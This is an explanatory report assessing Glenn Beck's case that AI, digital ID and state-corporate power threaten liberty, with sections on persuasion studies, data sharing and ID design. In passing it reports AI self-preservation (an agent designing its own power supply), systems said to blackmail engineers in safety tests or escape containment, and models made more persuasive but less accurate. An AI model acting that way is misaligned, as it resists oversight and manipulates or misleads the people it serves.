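# Glenn Beck's argument that AI threatens liberty, privacy and self-government

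## Who is Glenn Beck, and where does his case against AI come from?

Glenn Beck (born 1964) is an American conservative radio host and author, and a co-founder of Blaze Media, a broadcasting and news company based in Irving, Texas. He argues that artificial intelligence (AI) will let governments and large companies surveil, manipulate and control people on a scale that free societies have not faced. He ties this danger to digital identity systems, digital money and the merging of state and corporate power. His concern about that merger is the oldest part of the argument, as he was warning about alliances of officials, bankers and executives well before he said much about AI.

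Beck's talk radio programme started in Tampa, Florida, in 2000, went national two years later and now airs on more than 400 stations. He also hosted television shows on CNN's Headline News from 2006 and on Fox News from 2009 to 2011. He then left to build TheBlaze, a subscription network that merged with another conservative outlet in 2018 to form Blaze Media. In Barrett Media's *Glenn Beck Reflects on Leaving Fox News to Launch Blaze Media*, he recalled noticing at Fox "the number of hands that everything had to go through" before it aired. He also said he trusts none of today's online platforms because they will not disclose how their algorithms work.

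Beck's audience is hard to measure because no ratings firm publishes national figures for individual American radio hosts. The trade magazine Talkers has estimated that he has about 10 million listeners a week, but it calls its estimates non-scientific. Radio Online's *TSL Power 50 Ranks Top Streaming Talk Shows of 2025* lists his show fifth, but that ranking covers only listening tracked through one company's platform.

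Beck calls himself a conservative with libertarian leanings. He left the Republican Party in 2015 because he thought it had not fought hard enough against Barack Obama's health-care law and immigration reform. He is a constitutionalist who habitually asks whether Congress ever voted for what he is discussing. He is also a Christian, a member of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and he often talks about AI as a form of idolatry. In a conversation that Blaze Media wrote up, he told the talk-show host Dave Rubin that the engineers building AI "feel like they're making a god."

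### An older story about central power

During the Obama years Beck's main target was progressivism, which he called "the cancer in America" in a 2010 speech to conservative activists. He used the name "Crime Inc." for a set of politicians, foundations, unions and banks that he accused of secretly working to transform the country. The dystopian novel *Agenda 21*, published under his name in 2012, took its title from a United Nations plan for sustainable development. The Southern Poverty Law Center (2012), a civil-rights group that monitors the far right, reviewed it with contempt and repeated a Salon report that another writer, Harriet Parke, had conceived and written the story. In an afterword, Beck anticipated the charge of promoting a conspiracy theory.

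Beck's early broadcasts about AI were largely about jobs. He told the radio consultant Kevin Robinson that he has been warning about AI since the 1990s, and he recalls challenging the futurist Ray Kurzweil over it in 2011. In *Technology Rescues People From Poverty* (2017), the transcript of a November broadcast, he read out figures on industrial robots, according to which each new robot had replaced 5.6 workers in 2007 and 3.4 million jobs would be lost by 2025. He stressed that the figures did not include software or AI. Two months later he interviewed the novelist William Hertling, and Blaze Media's *Listen* (2018) lists among their questions whether people would be able to "opt out" of AI.

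### *The Great Reset*

The World Economic Forum is a Swiss-based organisation best known for its annual meeting of political and business leaders at Davos. In June 2020 it launched the Great Reset, an initiative on how to rebuild the world economy after the COVID-19 pandemic. Beck uses the phrase for something much larger, a plan for governments, banks and corporations to rule together.

He set out that reading in *The Great Reset: Joe Biden and the Rise of Twenty-First-Century Fascism* (January 2022), written with Justin Haskins, who directed the Stopping Socialism Center at the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank (The Washington Times, 2022). According to its publisher, the book describes an elite movement that works through banks, government programmes and environmental, social and governance (ESG) metrics, which rate companies on matters such as emissions and board make-up.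 On this account, if the movement succeeds, economic and social power will pass to large corporations, international institutions, banks and officials.

Beck explained the mechanism in Clay and Buck's *Glenn Beck on His New Book*, a radio interview from the week of publication. He said the Federal Reserve would begin testing how exposed each bank is to climate policy. A bank that lends to oil and gas drillers would look unsound, so it would stop lending to them. A manufacturer that sells parts to drillers would then get a poor score as well, and might lose its credit until it dropped those customers. Eventually the scores would extend to ordinary savers' retirement accounts. All of this would happen without Congress banning anything. "Whatever they decide they want to do extraconstitutional, they just do it," he said.

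This part of the book matters most for his later views on AI. Under the scheme he describes, a private firm can deny people something that the government could not lawfully forbid, and they have no vote on the decision and no way to challenge it in court.

In *The Great Reset is not a conspiracy to force changes*, Romero (2022) examined a claim closely related to Beck's wider thesis for PolitiFact. The commentator Liz Wheeler had said that the Great Reset would replace capitalism with something "mostly just fascism." Romero rated this false because the Forum had never advocated a totalitarian world government or an end to capitalism. Beck had already answered doubters in the Clay and Buck interview, saying that he and Haskins had taken everything from the planners' "own words," with "50 pages of fine-print footnotes" and no speculation.

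That reply settles less than Beck supposes, because the dispute is over what the Forum's words mean, not whether the initiative exists. *The Great Reset*, from the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, confirms that the Forum discusses the initiative many times on its own website, but finds many claims about it false. Quoting the Forum can show that it wanted companies to answer for climate and social goals, but can't by itself show that the purpose was control or that the Forum had any means of compelling anyone. In Maxwell School's *Barkun Quoted in Daily Beast Article on the Great Reset, Cyber Pandemic* (2022), Michael Barkun, a political scientist who studies conspiracy theories, says that when a large international body publishes a plan, however innocuous, conspiracists read it as "a blueprint for a global takeover." Beck does have a narrower point, which doesn't depend on believing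 in a conspiracy: lending rules can achieve things that legislatures never voted for, and one can object to that.

### *Dark Future*

Eighteen months later, Beck and Haskins published a second book, *Dark Future*, which added technology to the plot they had described. It responds to *The Great Narrative*, by Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, and Thierry Malleret. The book sold well, debuting at number 12 on Amazon's chart of most-sold non-fiction, according to Capital Research Center's *Is the Future Really That Dark?* In the publisher's summary, Beck and Haskins warn that leaders around the Forum mean to use AI, automation, robotics and virtual worlds to "seize control of economies and societies in North America and Europe" by 2030. They add that the governments of China and Russia are adopting their own technological controls. In *The next phase of the Great Reset may bring a dark future*,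 a sympathetic column for Blaze Media, Roth argues bluntly that the decay of Western values provides the opening for this shift in power, and that AI and robotics help to bring it about.

In 2017 Beck had presented automation as something that happened to workers, but now he attributed it to people with a motive. The objections to the first book also apply to this new claim about intent, because it rests on the same reading of the World Economic Forum's publications. His claim about what AI can do doesn't depend on the Forum, since a government or company with no connection to it could still use AI to watch people.

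Beck has also discussed digital money alongside AI on air, though it does not appear in the publisher's summary. Blaze Media presented his conversation with Rubin, for example, as a warning about both AI and central bank digital currency. A central bank digital currency is digital money that a central bank issues directly, and some designs would let the authorities trace or restrict how people spend it. Beck pairs it with digital ID, a proof of identity that a person holds on a phone or in an online account and that others can check electronically. He fears that such systems could be used to sort people. He told Rubin that modern technology makes it possible to "round people up and categorize them quickly," and compared this with what the Nazis had wanted to do.

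### From ChatGPT to "We are there"

OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The following spring, Beck told listeners "We have created Frankenstein" and described two dangers, according to Blaze Media's *Artificial intelligence is learning at an ALARMING rate. Are we PREPARED?* (19 April 2023). Somebody might order an algorithm to "cripple the United States," and it would either write out the steps or, given access to the internet, carry them out. Or the system might misread a harmless order and decide to kill all humans when told to protect the planet. AI safety researchers call the second danger misalignment, meaning that a system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend.

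Beck ruled out regulation because he thought it would only give the government more power. He offered an oddly small remedy instead, advising people to stop worshipping technology, rely on it less and spend more time with one another. That may be good advice for living, but it does nothing about a hostile state that controls an algorithm.

In 2025 Beck's warnings about AI became more exact and urgent, and his dates moved much closer. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. Both terms had already appeared in a book excerpt that Blaze Media ran under his name, which borrowed them from an AI executive's article in Forbes. In April 2025 Beck interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who warned in Blaze Media's *‘Permanent dystopia’* (2025) of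 a "reckless race" among the companies to build superintelligence. That July, in a Blaze Media write-up (2025) that became part of the record of a House of Representatives hearing, Beck described three stages of AI, from narrow AI built for particular tasks to AGI and then superintelligence. He said the world was still at the first stage, but the move from AGI to superintelligence might take a single night.

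Blaze Media's *18 months to dystopia* (2025), from late December, predicts that AI agents, which can send emails, spend money and do other tasks on their own, will be standard technology by Christmas 2026. In Blaze Media's *Elon Musk dropped a bloodcurdling AI bombshell for 2026* (2026), Beck took up Musk's guess that AGI would arrive that year. By June he was treating AGI as already here, on the word of the investor Marc Andreessen, although Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck warns* (2026) notes that Beck's own warnings had pointed to 2030 for years. In late July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said humanity was now "in the singularity," the supposed point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. Beck compared this to passing the point of no return around a black hole, saying "We are there" in Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck’s URGENT warning* (2026).

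Beck takes most of these dates from Musk, Andreessen and Altman but rejects their optimism. All three build or invest in AI and have reasons to describe its progress generously. Beck's definition of AGI also changes. In December 2025 it was a machine "as smart as man is on any given subject"; by March 2026 it was "smarter at everything than any human is," which is closer to superintelligence. The claim that AGI has arrived is much easier to defend under the December definition.

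Beck kept warning about global elites and government control even as his timeline for AI shortened. When Musk suggested that AI would make retirement savings pointless, Beck predicted that "the Davos crowd" would offer a permanent universal basic income, which would leave the population pacified and dependent. He preferred Milton Friedman's negative income tax, a payment to people on low earnings that shrinks gradually as they earn more. He opposed Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a sovereign wealth fund in AI, and Blaze Media's *Bernie Sanders drops radical new AI plan* (2026) reports his warning that government ownership of the big AI companies could end in disaster. In a column on the Stargate data-centre project, reproduced by The Glenn Beck Program, he wrote that AI was in the hands of the "same globalist corporations" that had pushed lockdowns and ESG rules.

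His remedies have also stayed similar. In 2022 he urged listeners to move their money to a local bank and get onto the zoning committee. In August 2026 he told towns to refuse data centres unless the builders offered something on the scale of abolishing property tax. But his objection to all regulation has softened. He has drafted a constitutional amendment to deny AI legal personhood, which means having rights and duties in law, and has signed public statements by AI safety researchers. He now also worries about AI that escapes anyone's control. The Glenn Beck Program's *Best of the Program* (2026), from July, advertises "terrifying stories of AI systems escaping containment."

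Beck still uses AI himself. He told Robinson about two systems of his own, Glenn AI, which draws on some 30 years of his broadcasts and writings, and George AI, which draws on his collection of founding-era documents. He said his AI cannot "hallucinate," or invent facts, because it cannot reach outside its library, but a model confined to a library still generates its own sentences and can get them wrong. He favours Anthropic's Claude for research, though he considers Grok, from Musk's xAI, the fairest. He has called the upside of AI for a small business or a single mother "staggering."

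### What the record consists of

Columns under Beck's own name are the safest guide to his views. Radio transcripts come next, though The Glenn Beck Program's *Evidence AI is REBELLING against its creators* is labelled a rush transcript that may contain errors. Much of the rest consists of short articles in which Blaze Media's staff summarise a video clip, mixing his words with theirs. For example, one article gives the Christmas 2026 forecast and the statement that AI is already "blackmailing engineers in safety tests" without quotation marks, so a reader cannot tell whether Beck put either point that way.

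Staff writers on Beck's website also make mistakes. *7 HORRIFYING new AI technologies*, an unsigned list that refers to Beck in the third person, misnames Duke University professor Nita Farahany as "Nita Robinson" when describing her talk on brain monitoring at the World Economic Forum.

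## How does he say AI would take away freedom, and do his examples hold up?

Beck makes his argument in pieces, across columns and broadcasts. Put in order, it has six steps:

1. Companies and government agencies already hold detailed records on nearly everyone.
2. AI makes it cheap to read all of those records.
3. Whoever owns the resulting profile can predict what a person will do, and steer it.
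4. Governments and companies pool this power.
5. People who know that someone is watching censor themselves or obey.
6. Nobody can undo the system once it is running.

The first two steps hold up better than the later ones, and Beck's own examples are seldom the best evidence for any of them.

### The Stargate column

Beck makes much of the argument in his 2025 column *Stargate's dark truth*, about the plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centres and the power to run them. He expects AI agents to take over people's calendars, travel and households, and says this convenience will lead to "dependence — and surveillance." He concludes, "AI isn't about helping you. It's about controlling you."

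Beck's main example is Larry Ellison, chairman of the software and cloud company Oracle, one of the Stargate partners. According to Beck, Ellison promised the most advanced surveillance system in human history and said, "Citizens will have to be on their best behavior." Ellison actually said that citizens "will be on their best behavior" because cameras would record and report on them all the time. The difference is small, but it turns a prediction into something closer to an order. Beck goes further in the column's opening line, where he says AI will "force" people to behave.

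Hetzner's (2024) *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state* reports that Ellison was answering questions at a meeting for financial analysts, which Oracle (2024) dates to 12 September 2024, four months before the Stargate announcement. A long extract in 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here* shows that he was talking largely about the police. He was promoting body cameras that never really switch off. An officer could ask for two minutes of privacy in the bathroom, but Oracle would keep recording, and a judge could later open the file. He brought up the Memphis case in which five officers beat a man to death, and said AI would have alerted the police chief at once. He said the police would be on their best behaviour as well.

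Beck leaves all of that out, but including it wouldn't make Ellison's vision much less alarming, because Ellison also wanted AI to watch feeds from schools, cars and drones, and he put no limit on his statement about citizens. Beck is roughly right about the scale, even though he got the wording wrong. He is less fair about a second Ellison remark, from a summit in Dubai in February 2025. Ellison said there that a government wanting to improve its population's health would have to bring together medical and genomic records. In Blaze Media's *Elon Musk’s AI 'singularity' WARNING explained*, Beck turns this into a plan to put "all of the world's data" into "this giant machine."

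The column's other examples are mixed. Beck is right that MGX, an Emirati investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi state, was one of Stargate's first equity funders, alongside SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle. He finds this sinister because the Emirati government is close to the World Economic Forum. A better reason for concern, which he doesn't mention, is that MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the Emirates' national security adviser. Microsoft agreed in September 2024 to buy electricity from a Three Mile Island reactor for 20 years, but it isn't buying the reactor, which belongs to Constellation Energy. The reactor that partly melted down in 1979 was a different one.

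Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, provides better support for the claim about cheap reading. He estimates that analysing video with a commercial model such as Google's Gemini costs roughly 10 cents an hour. At that price, watching one camera around the clock for a year costs a little under $900, far less than paying people to do it. Stanley expects the technology to spread from a few AI developers to ordinary security companies. However, 404 Media points out that false alarms and mistaken identities are common in the systems that police already use.

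### From reading people to steering them

Beck begins his account of what a profile allows with a question he recalls asking Kurzweil in 2011. According to a Blaze Media write-up, he asked how anyone could build a competitor to Google while using Google for the research. He argued that the company could watch every keystroke, work out what the person was building, and finish it first because it has the money and the distribution. "And so you become a serf," Beck said, because the lord of the manor takes your idea.

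This version of the exchange is Beck's own recollection, and he gives no example of it happening. It is still one of his more original arguments, because it requires no conspiracy or government involvement, only a company that can see what its future rivals are doing and has a motive to use that information. But the argument is about predicting what someone will invent, which is different from changing what that person wants.

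Beck made a stronger claim in June 2026, when he said that AI developers had spent years using Google's data to "map" human brains and learn how to manipulate people, which would bring "the death of free will." A year earlier, he had attacked Mark Zuckerberg's suggestion that AI could supply Americans with more friends. Zuckerberg had said that the average American has fewer than three and wants about 15. Beck replied that he would feel lucky to have three real friends, and that social media had already done much to isolate people. He thought Meta would have enormous power to manipulate people who confided in an AI friend.

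*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 900 Americans debated a set topic online against either another person or GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. Some opponents received a few facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had those facts, the odds that a participant moved towards its side were 81 per cent higher than in a debate with a person who didn't have them. Without them, GPT-4 had no clear advantage over a human. This fits Beck's fear well, since Google and Meta know far more about their users than those few facts.

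*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments, which tested 19 models on about 77,000 people in Britain across 707 political issues. Tailoring the argument to the individual made little difference, but extra training for persuasiveness raised a model's effect by as much as 51 per cent, and instructions on how to argue raised it by up to 27 per cent. These two methods also tended to make the models less accurate.

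If that result holds generally, Beck overstates the importance of the profile. The owner of a popular chatbot could shift opinion without knowing anything about its users. That is a different worry, because even the strictest privacy law would not prevent it. Neither experiment shows anything close to the death of free will. People changed their answers somewhat after a conversation they had agreed to have. Months of talk with a trusted artificial companion might do more, so Beck's warning about AI friends goes beyond the evidence but doesn't contradict it.

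### Sanders's plan and the vaccine comparison

Beck's fear of concentrated power is clearest in his attack on Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. A public fund would hold the shares, pay money directly to Americans and later help provide health care, education and housing. The government would also get voting shares and equal representation on each company's board, so it could block decisions that hurt the public.

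Beck accepts Sanders's premise, saying that AI developers "have taken and built this entire system on your back." Show notes for The Glenn Beck Program's *'The View' Host ADMITS She Would Vote for a Racist?!*, dated 2 June 2026, also advertise an explanation of where Sanders is "right and wrong" and mention pushback from subscribers. But Beck begged his audience not to let the government get "deeper in bed with these AI companies," according to Blaze Media. He said the plan would give Washington "unimaginable power," and he predicted that AI under politicians would turn out like the ZiL, a Soviet car he called the worst ever made.

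Those two predictions are hard to reconcile. A state that made AI as badly as the Soviet Union made cars would probably struggle to achieve total control, unless it neglected everything except surveillance. The point about power is stronger. Sanders cites Norway's oil fund and Alaska's dividend as models, but a government can collect dividends without directing a company, and Sanders wants the government to do both. Beck's co-author makes a similar complaint in *Bern notice* (Haskins, 2026) about a later bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would freeze advanced AI development and create a Cabinet-level regulator. Haskins objects that the bill "puts Washington in charge of tomorrow." Neither objection answers the serf argument, because if Google can treat people like serfs, leaving its ownership alone doesn't help them.

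To show what such partnerships lead to, Beck said that during the pandemic the government made secret agreements with companies like Pfizer to collect royalties on every vaccine sold. This claim has some basis. Government scientists helped invent the stabilised spike protein that both main American vaccines use, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) licensed the patents. Moderna paid $400 million for its licence. BioNTech, Pfizer's partner, agreed in 2024 to pay $791.5 million to settle a claim that it owed the NIH royalties.

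The royalties were real, but "secret agreements" is misleading because the companies disclosed the payments to investors. The NIH also had to press BioNTech for the money, which suggests the two weren't colluding. A patent royalty doesn't give the government a vote or a board seat either. The comparison is fair about the conflict of interest, because a government that earns money from a product has a reason to promote it.

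### Data sharing under Trump

The best American evidence for Beck's fourth step comes from the Trump administration, which he broadly supports. On 20 March 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to share unclassified data with one another, with the stated aim of fighting fraud and waste. The New York Times then reported that the administration had chosen Palantir, a data-analysis company co-founded by the investor Peter Thiel, to carry this out, and that this could create a single database on Americans. According to the Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Review and Literature Guide of Trump’s “One Big Beautiful Dataset”*, Palantir called the article "blatantly untrue" and said it never collects data to surveil Americans unlawfully. The White House has given few details.

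Palantir's denial doesn't address the worry that agencies will combine the data they already hold, which they need software to do. Its technology chief, Shyam Sankar, has said that the company has no data of its own and that critics might as well accuse Excel of surveillance. Reason, a libertarian magazine, says the tools help the authorities use the information they have more than they help them watch people. This concern is close to Beck's first two steps, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone builds one master database.

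Immigration enforcement is further along. MPR News' *How Palantir, the secretive tech company, is rising in the Trump era* (2025) describes a $30 million contract for Palantir to build a platform that tracks migrants' movements in real time for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In January 2026 Fortune (2026) covered allegations that ICE uses a Palantir tool with data from Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A lawsuit by 404 Media and the Freedom of the Press Foundation brought out documents about the agreement behind it. People gave Medicaid those details to get medical care, and using them for deportation would be the sort of repurposing Beck warns about.

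Many on the American right have objected to Palantir's government work. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, has twice compiled lists of right-leaning critics of that work. The first, *We're headed to a surveillance state* by Dowe and Van Bloem, quotes Steve Bannon, Tucker Carlson and Joe Rogan. The second, *President mass surveillance* by VanDowe and Van Bloem, runs into June 2026. Beck is on neither list, which suggests that he hasn't made Palantir a cause, though he talks for hours every weekday and may have criticized it on air. On Beck's network, Daniel Horowitz warned that AI would cement the surveillance state, in Blaze Media's *Is the AI boom really about intelligence* (2026). Beck's plea in June 2026 not to let "our government" get closer to AI companies, read plainly, includes Trump's government, but his target that day was Sanders. In the Stargate column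 he agreed with Trump that America rather than China should master AGI, and warned only against reckless speed.

A 2026 dispute counts against the idea that companies and the state simply merge. Anthropic, whose Claude was then the only AI model used in the military's most sensitive work, refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that fire without human involvement, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes." *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) reports that when talks failed, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. A company can therefore refuse the government's demands, but other suppliers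 will have noticed the consequences.

Ma (2025), in *Larry Ellison once predicted ‘citizens will be on their best behavior’*, notes that a deal Trump cleared by executive order put Oracle in line to oversee security and the recommendation algorithm for TikTok's American users. This supports Beck's argument better than anything Ellison told the analysts.

### Obedience and the cage

Beck also uses Ellison's remark as evidence that people under surveillance will obey, but it proves very little because it is a sales forecast. 404 Media reports that the evidence that body cameras improve police conduct is weak, partly because officers caught on film often escape serious consequences. Hetzner mentions a Miami-Dade officer whose colleagues' cameras recorded him using excessive force on the football player Tyreek Hill.

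People with no union or badge to protect them may be easier to frighten. Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects around June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American internet surveillance. Readership fell abruptly, although reading an encyclopaedia is legal. This supports Beck's point about self-censorship, and it happened without any fear of AI.

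In the Stargate column and the Kurzweil story, Beck is concerned with whether people keep "control of our own thoughts and our own ideas" before they say anything. He doesn't discuss censorship in the usual sense, where software removes or buries posts, in either one. He does distrust the platforms' undisclosed algorithms, but he has not made that complaint part of this argument.

In the last step of his argument, Beck calls AI "the perfect jailer" and writes that once people build the cage, they may never find a way out. His one piece of evidence that the machine itself might resist is a test in which an AI agent told to preserve itself began designing its own electricity supply. He doesn't say who ran the test. He also tells readers that they can't stop Stargate, then urges them to build a "parallel movement" of decentralisation and liberty as the antidote, which makes sense only if escape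 is still possible.

Parts of the system can plainly be reversed. A later president can revoke the data-sharing order, and the government dropped Anthropic within weeks of a defence official telling Axios that "we need them and we need them now." But an agency keeps its records when it changes supplier, and revoking the order doesn't erase copies already made. VanDowe and Van Bloem record that the Infowars host Harrison Smith has raised the related danger that a later administration would inherit the tools, and that Joe Kent, a former Trump official, told him he shared the suspicion. It seems fair to call the system hard to reverse, but the claim that it can "never" be reversed is a guess.

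### The objection from other conservatives

Some conservatives think this way of talking about AI blames the wrong party. Bolt (2026) argues in *Fear the Government Bureaucrat, Not AI* that the real concerns are misuse and who controls the power, not AI itself. The privacy advocate Naomi Brockwell gives the reason in *Government Control in the Digital Age* (Stossel, 2025): "Governments, unlike companies, can throw you in jail."

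Beck would accept most of this. His Stargate column ends by asking who is building AI and why, and his case against Sanders assumes that a bad company becomes far worse with the state on its board. His May 2026 remarks in Blaze Media's *Today’s tech could make Hitler look like a rookie* (2026) are about rulers as much as machines. He disagrees with Bolt about companies, which he thinks can make serfs of people without help from officials, and about AI that might escape everyone's control.

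He also has a good reply about the labor that surveillance requires, though he doesn't put it this way. Until recently, officials with bad intentions needed many clerks and informers to go through everyone's records, and those people could leak, refuse or fall behind.

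## Why does he treat digital ID as the key to control?

Beck thinks a digital ID will tie a person's health records, money, travel and online activity to one identity, so that governments or companies can make access to any of them conditional. In Blaze Media's *Glenn Beck sounds the alarm on Apple’s digital ID* (2025), he calls it "your one universal key." Whoever controls the ID could track everything a person uses it for, and could also disable it.

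Beck's focus on digital ID fits well with his argument about AI. A hospital, a bank and an airline may each file the same person under a different number, which makes their records hard to combine. A shared ID removes that difficulty, and AI makes the combined records usable because it can read them with little effort.

Beck doesn't explain how digital ID and AI are linked in his main statements on either subject. His Stargate column, which warns at length about AI surveillance, never mentions digital ID. Blaze Media's accounts of his broadcasts on the British and Apple schemes don't mention AI. The jacket of *Dark Future*, by Beck and Haskins, lists AI and central bank digital currencies side by side as tools of the same elites, but doesn't explain how they work together. He comes closest in a radio broadcast from the day of the 2022 State of the Union address, *This ‘Digital ID’ would control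 EVERYTHING in your life*, where he reads out a proposal for a digital assistant that manages a person's permissions automatically. The link is therefore an inference from separate pieces, though he would probably accept it.

### How a digital ID check works

A digital ID check involves an issuer, such as a state motor vehicle department; a holder, who has the ID on her phone; and a business that wants to verify something about her. For example, an American shop selling her wine needs proof that she is over 21.

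In a design that reports back to the department, her phone gives the shop's reader her licence details, including her name and licence number. The reader then checks with the department's server that the licence is valid. The server confirms this and can record who she is, where she is and when she was there. If she also uses the ID at a pharmacy, a casino and a clinic, the department builds up a record of where she goes and when. The department can also set the server to reject her licence, and her ID then fails everywhere at once.

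With selective disclosure, when the department issues the licence, it turns each fact, including the bare statement "over 21," into a code that doesn't reveal the fact, and digitally signs the list of codes. The shop's reader requests only the "over 21" statement, and the woman approves. Her phone sends that statement, the signed list and the extra data needed to recreate the matching code. The reader recreates the code, finds it on the list and checks the signature with a public key it downloaded earlier. Because the reader never contacts the department, the department learns nothing about the wine. The shop learns that she is over 21, but not her name or birthday.

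But a signature that looks the same every time works like a serial number, and a company that supplies readers to hundreds of shops could use it to follow her. In his July testimony to a House subcommittee, *Emerging Fraud Threats and the Evolving Fraud Landscape*, Stanley (2026) therefore also asks for "unlinkable presentations", so that a shop can't tell that today's beer buyer bought wine last week. Her phone could carry a supply of single-use credentials, or use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else.

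| Beck's fear | ID that reports each check | Selective disclosure, unlinkable, no report |
|---|---|---|
| Officials track where people go | Justified: the server can log every check | Not through the ID, though cameras and bank cards still leave records |
| One ID joins up all of a person's records | Justified if every check carries the same number | Largely avoided, unless businesses ask for names anyway |
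| Officials switch off a person's access | Justified: the server can refuse at once | Harder, but the issuer can still decline to renew the ID |
| Nobody can live normally without the ID | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |

Cryptography can't stop people from being refused service. If the law lets a restaurant turn away unvaccinated people, it can do so with a check that reveals nothing about them except that they aren't vaccinated. Beck tends to treat being watched and being refused as one danger, but they need different remedies.

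Stanley shares much of Beck's alarm, but his reasoning doesn't require a plot. He told Congress that a badly designed digital ID would be a "super ID" that works like an electronic ankle monitor, and he warned of a "checkpoint society." He argues that businesses rarely ask for proof of identity online because it is slow and expensive, but that once it takes one tap, they will ask all the time, whether to target advertising, keep out bots or charge different customers different prices. He wants legal limits on when a business may demand ID, and a right to use paper or plastic ID instead. About one in ten Americans, and more than one in five of those over 65, have no smartphone.

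But Stanley thinks better designs exist, and he praises Utah's State-Endorsed Digital Identity as one. He objects that many states are choosing something worse. About 20 already offer mobile driver's licences, based on an international standard that has included provisions for central tracking. He isn't sure whether the latest version still does, because only those who pay for the standard can read it, and they may not share it. He also says the standard doesn't require unlinkable checks or protect people against abusive revocation. His evidence gives Beck a good deal of support on the licences now spreading in America.

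Beck's own network has published a similar argument for better design. Laidlaw (2026), in *Can we have online safety without total surveillance?*, calls the current age-verification bills largely a government power grab, but argues that age checks don't have to take away people's privacy.

### The World Economic Forum's report

The proposal that Beck read out in 2022 came from the World Economic Forum's *Advancing Digital Agency* (2022), a report by a task force on "data intermediaries." These are third parties that would manage people's data for them, because nobody has time to read every privacy notice. Stanford HAI's *Advancing the Case for Data Intermediaries* (2022), by a co-author of the report, describes their purpose as protecting consumer data.

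Beck told listeners that the Forum wanted to gather people's medical, financial and travel histories and use them to decide who could open bank accounts, book trips, cross borders or vote. The phrases he quoted come from a diagram in the report called "Identity in everyday lives," which lists activities where people have to identify themselves. Banks and border guards asked for identification long before 2022, and the diagram contains no proposal to use digital ID to decide who may vote.

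Beck had better grounds for his point about loans. The report says the scope of digital identity is "evolving" and can include credit and medical histories, online purchases, and inferences from them, such as a bank's judgment of whether someone is a good borrower. It also predicts that the focus will shift from verified facts towards "profiles and inferences about a person." This is very close to what Beck fears, and the transparency and auditing the report calls for would not stop a bank from acting on a bad inference.

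Beck left out the parts of the report that count against his reading. It recommends giving only the minimum information for each purpose and mentions an ID that would answer questions like "are you over 18?" without handing over data. He also seems to have misunderstood the digital assistant. In the report, a person sets permissions in advance and an AI agent uses the ID to find and follow them, but Beck presents this as part of a system that decides what the person may do.

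He also accused the Forum of praising governments for harvesting vaccine data "without notice or consent." The passage says that reusing such data doesn't require notice and consent "per se" if it happens in a controlled environment that releases findings but not the data. Beck read that qualification aloud too, but garbled it. One can still object to the reuse, because people showed vaccine passports to get into restaurants, not to take part in research.

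### Britain's plan for workers

Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, presented digital ID as compulsory for workers. In September 2025 he said, "You will not be able to work in the United Kingdom" without one. Beck replied that the real aim was to "control your every movement, your every thought, your every word," according to Blaze Media's *Digital ID mandate FORCED on UK citizens is a warning to America*.

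The plan was much narrower. The ID would have held a name, date of birth, nationality or residency status and a photo, according to Full Fact's *Is Labour on track to introduce mandatory digital IDs* (2026). Retired people and others who weren't working would not have needed one. The government hoped the ID would eventually make it simpler to apply for driving licences, childcare and welfare, but said people could still use those services without it.

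Beck also predicted that medical, banking and travel records would end up in a central database. Dunlop and Rutter write in *Andy Burnham’s ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, that the plan was to keep data within departments. This only partly answers Beck, because the government also wanted to link the data that different services held on each person, and a common ID can do that without a single database. Beck also argued that employers who already break the law would ignore the new ID. Dunlop and Rutter agree with him here, writing that the government never explained why such employers would check it more carefully than paper documents.

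The compulsory element lasted less than four months. Nearly three million people signed a petition against digital ID, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government opens consultation on digital ID scheme* (2026). In January 2026 ministers said employers could accept other digital proof, including biometric passports. Many news outlets reported that the government had scrapped compulsory ID, but Full Fact's *Digital ID* (2026) quotes Starmer insisting that the checks themselves would still be digital and mandatory. The government then promoted the ID as a voluntary way to access public services, consulted on it in March and announced a bill.

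Andy Burnham, who replaced Starmer in July 2026, dropped the scheme. According to New Vision's *UK's next PM scraps digital ID scheme* (2026), his spokesperson said the time and resources would go where they were most needed, such as "helping with the cost of living." Employers must still check that staff have the right to work, and Dunlop and Rutter presume that these checks will become digital through private verification companies.

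Beck had warned that Britain's scheme would grow until it controlled everything, but it shrank and then disappeared. He could fairly answer that it shrank because millions of people objected, as he had urged Americans to do. He could also point out that ministers first stressed illegal working as the reason for the scheme, and later stressed easier access to public services. But the British case shows that voters and politicians can stop a national ID even after a prime minister has promised to impose it.

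### Apple's Digital ID

Apple's Digital ID, which launched in November 2025, lets Americans store passport details in the Wallet app on their phones. When Beck discussed it that December, travellers could show it at security checkpoints in more than 250 American airports, according to Blaze Media. Apple described it as "not a replacement" for a physical passport.

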